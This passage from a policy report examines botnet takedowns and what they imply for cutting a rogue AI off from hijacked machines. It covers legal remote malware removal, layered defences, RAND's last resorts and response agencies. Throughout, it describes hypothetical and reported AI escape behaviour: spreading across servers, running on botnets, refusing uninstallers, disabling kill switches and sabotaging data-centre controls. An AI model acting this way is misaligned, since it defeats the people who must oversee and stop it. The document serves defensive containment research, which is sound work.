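| Virut, 2013 | Cutting communications | −21.7% | +113.8% |

The two largest lasting falls followed physical seizures of servers. Edwards and colleagues warn that the seizures may not have caused the falls, and two cases are too few to tell. Police who can seize equipment may also have better information or more cooperative partners abroad.

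The increases are harder to interpret. The study measured spam from every source, so the 114 per cent rise after the Virut takedown doesn't mean that Virut returned at twice its old size. Other spammers may have expanded to replace it, as other botnets did after Rapper Bot was taken down, or the rise may have been unrelated to the takedown. The Mariposa takedown more clearly failed. Mariposa's operators regained control soon after defenders took over the servers, and used the botnet to attack internet providers.

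*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) found a similar difference between methods in individual botnets. It used a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products to follow three malware families that police targeted in late 2015. The use of servers to distribute Dorkbot and Upatre fell sharply after operations that included seizures. Dridex's distribution kept growing throughout a 60-day sinkhole operation and for nearly three months afterwards, then declined.

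The researchers couldn't say why Dridex grew. Police may have sinkholed the servers that gave orders but not those that spread the malware, or Dridex's operators may have worked harder because they knew police were after them. Dorkbot's activity was erratic both before and after its takedown, and the police operation that preceded Upatre's decline targeted Dyre, a different malware family that Upatre had been installing. So the study is only modest evidence that seizures work better than sinkholes.

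The most recent measurements concern booters, websites where customers pay a few dollars to have someone else's site flooded with traffic. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two waves of domain seizures, 49 in December 2022 and 13 in May 2023. Some of the researchers had helped police decide which sites to target. More than half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those in the second wave came back, typically within two days.

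The first wave cut flood attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, but for six weeks at most, and the second made little difference. The sites that returned suffered a more lasting loss, with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before. British police had also set up fake booters to catch and warn customers, and online discussions suggested that people had become more nervous about using such services. Vu and colleagues report that some operators left the business.

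A booter can replace its domain name in a day but needs longer to regain its customers' trust. A rogue AI that used a botnet only for itself would have no customers to lose. It might also rebuild its servers at least as fast as the booters did, since Gemini took only six minutes to move a criminal's small botnet. But an AI cut off from its hijacked machines would have to get back into them or find new ones, whereas booters that rent attack capacity from others have no infected devices to recover.

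### Changing software on a victim's computer

Unlike seizing a domain name, sending an uninstaller to an infected computer changes a machine whose owner has committed no crime.

In the United States, the FBI relies on search warrants to do this. Before December 2016, judges could generally approve searches only within their own districts, which was impractical against a botnet spread over the whole country. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets a single judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts. The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying data, so the government in effect treats deleting malware as a form of seizure. Agents must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but they can get permission to notify them afterwards, as they did with PlugX.

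The legal basis is less clear for Sality. CrowdStrike, a private company, changed the lists of peers on infected machines in many countries. It worked with the Justice Department and the FBI, but neither the company nor the department mentioned a court order for those changes when announcing the operation. Sekoia had been more cautious with PlugX and let each country decide whether to act on the infected machines there.

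The main objection to removing malware remotely is that the computers' owners haven't agreed to it and usually don't know it is happening. A faulty uninstaller could stop a computer that a hospital or factory depends on, and the owner would not know why. The Santa Barbara researchers avoided changing Torpig's settings partly for this reason. Some people also object on principle to police entering innocent people's computers, even to help them, because police might later use the same power for other purposes.

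Officials reply that the police do very little on the computers. The Justice Department said that in the Emotet and Qakbot operations, officers dealt only with what the criminals had installed and did not touch the owners' information. A judge has to approve a US warrant beforehand, and the FBI tested the command to delete PlugX before using it. Leaving the malware in place is also dangerous. An Emotet infection in 2017 disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million.

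This answers the worry about privacy well, but the worry about mistakes less well, because a file can do damage without reading anyone's documents. The official announcements report no damage, but the agencies that ran the operations wrote them. A US judge's approval also doesn't settle the matter for computers abroad. The FBI's servers sent the Qakbot uninstaller to machines in the United States "and elsewhere", and the botnet's records covered 230 countries and territories, only seven of which took part in the operation.

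The limits that protect owners also leave the clean-up incomplete, because police who may remove only one criminal group's malware have to leave every other group's in place. That can include malware able to reinstall what they removed, as TrickBot did with Emotet.

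## Proposals for cutting a rogue AI off from hijacked machines

Takedowns work against criminals partly because ordinary malware can do little without orders. An AI can decide for itself what to do next, so a takedown might cripple it or hardly affect it, depending on what it uses the infected devices for.

### Cutting connections, removing copies and cleaning up early

Defenders could cut the AI's connections to the devices, remove its copies from them, or reduce the number of infected devices before any AI tries to take them over.

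If an AI runs elsewhere and uses a botnet to relay its traffic, cutting the connections would deprive it of the devices, just as it would a criminal. The AI would keep running, though, and could rent other connections. A model split across many weak devices, like the fifteen TV boxes, would stop altogether. Complete copies on machines with good graphics cards would be affected least, because each could keep running alone, though they could no longer coordinate.

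Defenders also have to find the connections. Internet providers can discard traffic to a known control server, but they can't see where traffic is going inside Tor, a volunteer-run anonymity network. The March 2026 report on autonomous hacking agents cites an estimate that a defender spending about $80,000 a month on running Tor relays would have a 90 per cent chance of locating a particular hidden server within a month. A government could afford that, but a control server can move within minutes, so it may move before it is found.

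Removing copies is harder, since any copy that defenders miss could spread again. Police removed Emotet and Qakbot by sending files that the malware accepted, but a rogue AI might reject any file they sent. Some malware has a kill switch, and someone used one against the Mozi botnet in 2023. According to the March report, a rogue AI would be safe from a kill switch only if it never had one, disabled it, or had a developer who refused to use it.

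Defenders might also feed a rogue AI text or data that makes it malfunction. The report calls this a speculative moonshot, because defenders would know little about the model and might have only brief contact with it. An AI running on an open-weight model would be easier to attack this way, since defenders could download the same model and practise on it.

Defenders can clean infected devices early without finding the AI, but how much this helps depends on what the AI would use the devices for. An AI that uses them for their home internet addresses needs only a few, and cleaning nine in ten of Kimwolf's two million TV boxes would still have left 200,000. Servers with graphics chips are much scarcer, so each one that defenders clean or secure does more to limit where an AI can run.

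### Four layers of defence

The March report arranges its proposed defences in four layers. The last column of the table applies them to botnets.

| Layer | Aim | Examples | Effect on hijacked devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of dangerous AI systems | Guarding model weights, giving trusted defenders access first | Keeps the most capable models off them |
| Defend | Leave attackers fewer ways in | Finding and fixing software flaws automatically | Leaves fewer devices to infect |
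| Detect | Notice AI-run attacks early | Decoy computers, shared incident reports | Shows which devices an AI is using |
| Disrupt | Weaken or stop an AI already at work | Checks on buyers of computing power, blocking traffic | Cuts the AI off from devices and rented servers |

The paper describes these measures as illustrative starting points, not validated solutions, and says that many are still theoretical. It offers some evidence for the individual parts. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 68 per cent, at an average of $152 a task.

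But a fix protects a device only after someone installs it. In industry figures the report cites, organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Attackers took an average of five days to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw, according to the same report. Flaws in home devices probably take even longer to fix. Finding flaws faster would do little to protect routers like the ones C0XMO infects, whose owners have left an old, well-known flaw unfixed.

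Decoys look more promising for detection. In one experiment the report cites, AI attackers spent about 90 per cent of their commands on decoy systems. But Griffioen's decoys worked against Mirai because infected devices attacked them, and an AI that only relayed its traffic through a TV box might never contact a decoy.

### Customer checks and incident reports

According to the report, computing power is the one thing an autonomous agent can't do without, so sellers should know who is buying it. The report found that cloud providers' current checks mainly confirm that a customer can pay. It proposes checks designed for AI agents, which would establish who deployed an agent, whether it was acting in that person's interest and whether anyone had tampered with it. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges would make similar checks, with stricter rules for larger transactions.

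A provider that suspected a rogue AI was running on its machines could start by suspending the AI's login or slowing the chips it was using. If there were strong evidence of a serious threat, staff could cut the power, network or cooling by hand, in case the AI had sabotaged the digital controls.

Customer checks by cloud providers would make it harder for a rogue AI to rent computing, but they wouldn't directly affect hijacked machines, which the AI doesn't buy from anyone. An AI using a stolen cloud account would also look like the customer who had passed the checks. Stricter rules could therefore make hijacking more attractive. They still seem worthwhile, because buying cloud computing is otherwise one of an agent's easiest options. Similar checks by residential proxy companies would do more about botnets, if the companies' resellers made them too.

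Another proposal is for companies and governments to share reports of suspicious AI behaviour. A rogue AI might leave traces with several cloud providers in several countries, none of which could recognise the whole operation from its own records. A central clearing house could combine the reports. Possible hosts include NIST, the US standards agency, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

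*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment if necessary. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this might help, because Hugging Face knew about the break-in days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The deadline wouldn't have made OpenAI find the problem sooner, since it starts only at discovery. But the proposal counts any event that weakens a developer's documented case for a system's safety as an incident, so developers might also have to report early warnings like the one OpenAI's monitoring had raised.

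### RAND's last resorts

These measures assume that defenders have time and that the damage is limited. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research institute RAND, considers a much worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. The paper covers only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice, so it leaves out local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

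The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding would cut it to about a tenth. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the method may not be viable. It seems especially unsuitable against a botnet, because the devices are spread across homes in many countries.

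The second option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thought might be done in three ways:

- **Routing:** The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop telling other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies, many of them foreign, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
- **Domain names:** The United States could try to shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters there, so Vermeer considered this more tractable. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. The PlugX worm already did.
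- **Cables and exchanges:** Disconnecting the buildings where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents would slow traffic considerably. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and more than 600 active or planned cables, and Vermeer judged a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time.

An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet, and police could not send an uninstaller to infected machines. Hospitals, banks and power companies would lose connections they depend on.

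Vermeer's third option is to release software against the AI. One version, called "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would break into computers running the rogue AI and delete it.

Both are forms of displacement, so the software would have to break into each machine, and the rogue AI may have closed the way in. Digital vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. A kill switch would let people stop the software afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it first.

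A hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too, but it could run in well-equipped data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for processing power. Vermeer considered software more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. The paper concludes that governments should plan with other countries in advance, and that prevention matters most because there are no reliable remedies.

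### Welchia, Hajime and BrickerBot

People have already released programs that spread to vulnerable devices without permission, either to protect the devices or to disable them. None of these programs was used against an AI, but they show what can go wrong even against a simple opponent.

Welchia, a Windows worm that appeared in August 2003, is the closest precedent for a hunter/killer program. It entered computers through the same flaw as Blaster, a worm that was spreading at the time, then deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004. Welchia repaired some computers, but it searched for new ones so aggressively that its traffic overloaded networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada, and the US State Department's system for screening visa applicants went down for several hours.

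Hajime, a gentler peer-to-peer botnet that researchers discovered in October 2016, closes some of the openings that Mirai uses and has no known attack function. Its author left a message claiming to be a well-meaning hacker who was securing systems. The security company Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 infected devices in April 2017. But Hajime's protection disappears when a device restarts, so it has to infect the device again before more harmful malware does. Owners also had to trust an anonymous person who could have sent their devices new software at any time.

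Hajime also kept spreading for years after that person stopped updating it. Digital vermin released by a government could likewise outlast the emergency, and it would be much less benign than Hajime because it would be designed to use up the processing power of the computers it occupied.

BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, made vulnerable devices unusable by damaging their software and settings. Its author presented this as harsh treatment for an internet full of insecure devices. When announcing the project's end that December, the author claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, a number nobody has confirmed. The author also took credit for a July attack that affected more than 60,000 modems used by customers of two Indian internet providers.

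BrickerBot removed devices more permanently than Hajime did, because a device that no longer works can't join a botnet. But the owners lost their internet connections and may have bought equally insecure replacements. Vulnerable devices didn't run out, and criminals were still competing for them years after BrickerBot's author stopped.

All three programs ran on people's computers without their consent or a court's approval. The FBI's removal of PlugX was slower and reached far fewer machines, but a judge approved it and it was tested first. For ordinary botnets, that is clearly the better method. A fast-spreading AI would put pressure on governments to act more like Welchia's creator, with less time for testing and much more capable software.

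### Who would respond

The closest thing to an emergency service for hijacked home devices is the group that already carries out takedowns: police, prosecutors, security companies and the national teams that warn owners. They have legal powers and experience, but they are slow. US authorities took months to start removing PlugX, whereas one of Palisade's agents spread to three servers within hours.

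*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes who could act against an AI running in a US data centre. The developer or cloud provider could first disconnect the AI or revoke its logins, and then the developer could shut down the model. If that failed, the data centre's operator could close the facility, network companies could be legally compelled to disconnect it, and finally a utility could cut its electricity.

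Each of these steps may fail. The AI may have logins that nobody knows about, or copies on computers its developer doesn't control. Cutting the electricity may not work, because in two recent events data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough, and that a court order was the realistic option if companies refused to act.

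An AI is easier to cut off if it runs on identifiable hardware and can't quickly move elsewhere. An AI spread over a botnet can't be cut off by disconnecting a single building. Its computers belong to thousands of people who don't know they are involved, and many of them live outside the country that wants to act.

RAND tested how US officials might handle a still larger incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the advisers learned that rogue AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

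Participants favoured preparing for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted rapid cooperation with China to contain a rogue AI if the AI was responsible. Hijacked devices would make it harder to identify the attacker, since it is hard to tell who sent traffic that comes from an ordinary home router. Participants also wanted a plan to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down, and said that the United States lacked both the plan and the means to carry it out. Only 17 of the 50 participants in these 2025 exercises were current or former government officials, so their views are informed opinion rather than an audit of what agencies can do.

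In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA (the US civilian cyber security agency) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules requiring AI companies to report incidents. The Future Society's *AI security policy* argues that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it, and that the US has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

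China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Strategist, an Australian policy website, reports that national guidelines also set out severity levels and a four-phase response. This gives officials a procedure to start from, but listing AI incidents as emergencies doesn't show that anyone can remove an AI from hijacked devices.

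There is also very little research on how to contain and neutralise an AI that is already out of control, according to Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for doing so. When a LessWrong user asked which agency would shut down a rogue AI, one person suggested that cybercrime units must be part of the answer. The user who asked thought any agency seriously considered for the job should practise with simulated shutdowns. Botnet takedowns would give a cybercrime unit some real practice, although against opponents that adapt more slowly than a rogue AI would.

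### Clean up botnets or guard the models?

If takedowns are useful practice, cleaning up botnets might count as AI safety work in its own right. One argument is that it works no matter who built the AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also protect people from one that obeyed a criminal or a rogue state. They would also make open-source AI less dangerous, which securing models at their source can't do. The essay is about much broader defences, but its reasoning applies to botnet clean-up too, because owners can still repair routers that an open-weight model might use, even after people have downloaded the model and nobody can recall it.

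Even partial clean-up can help. The March report describes a possible future in which rogue AIs survive and overrun unprotected computers, but steady pressure from the authorities stops them from spreading further. Clean-up would also reduce fraud, ransomware and attacks on websites, even if no rogue AI ever appears.

The case for concentrating on model weights and data centres is that they matter more to a capable AI and there are far fewer of them to protect. The weights of leading models are often terabytes, so a data centre can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves it. According to the March report, this could stretch a theft from days to months or longer, perhaps until newer models had overtaken the stolen one. No comparable control exists for millions of TV boxes, and an AI that lost its infected boxes could still rent home connections.

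For the most capable AIs, the second view is more convincing. The March report itself predicts that a self-sustaining rogue AI would resemble a botnet running on AI chips rather than household devices. However, guarding weights does nothing about models that are already public, which are the ones criminals can install on hijacked machines today.

The two priorities overlap on servers like those in the ShadowRay campaign, which were hijacked and had serious computing power. Finding and closing exposed AI clusters, or removing malware from office computers that hold cloud logins, would probably do more to limit a rogue AI than cleaning the same number of routers. Defenders can achieve more with household devices by working through the few companies that supply or connect them, as they did with Kimwolf, than by repairing each device.
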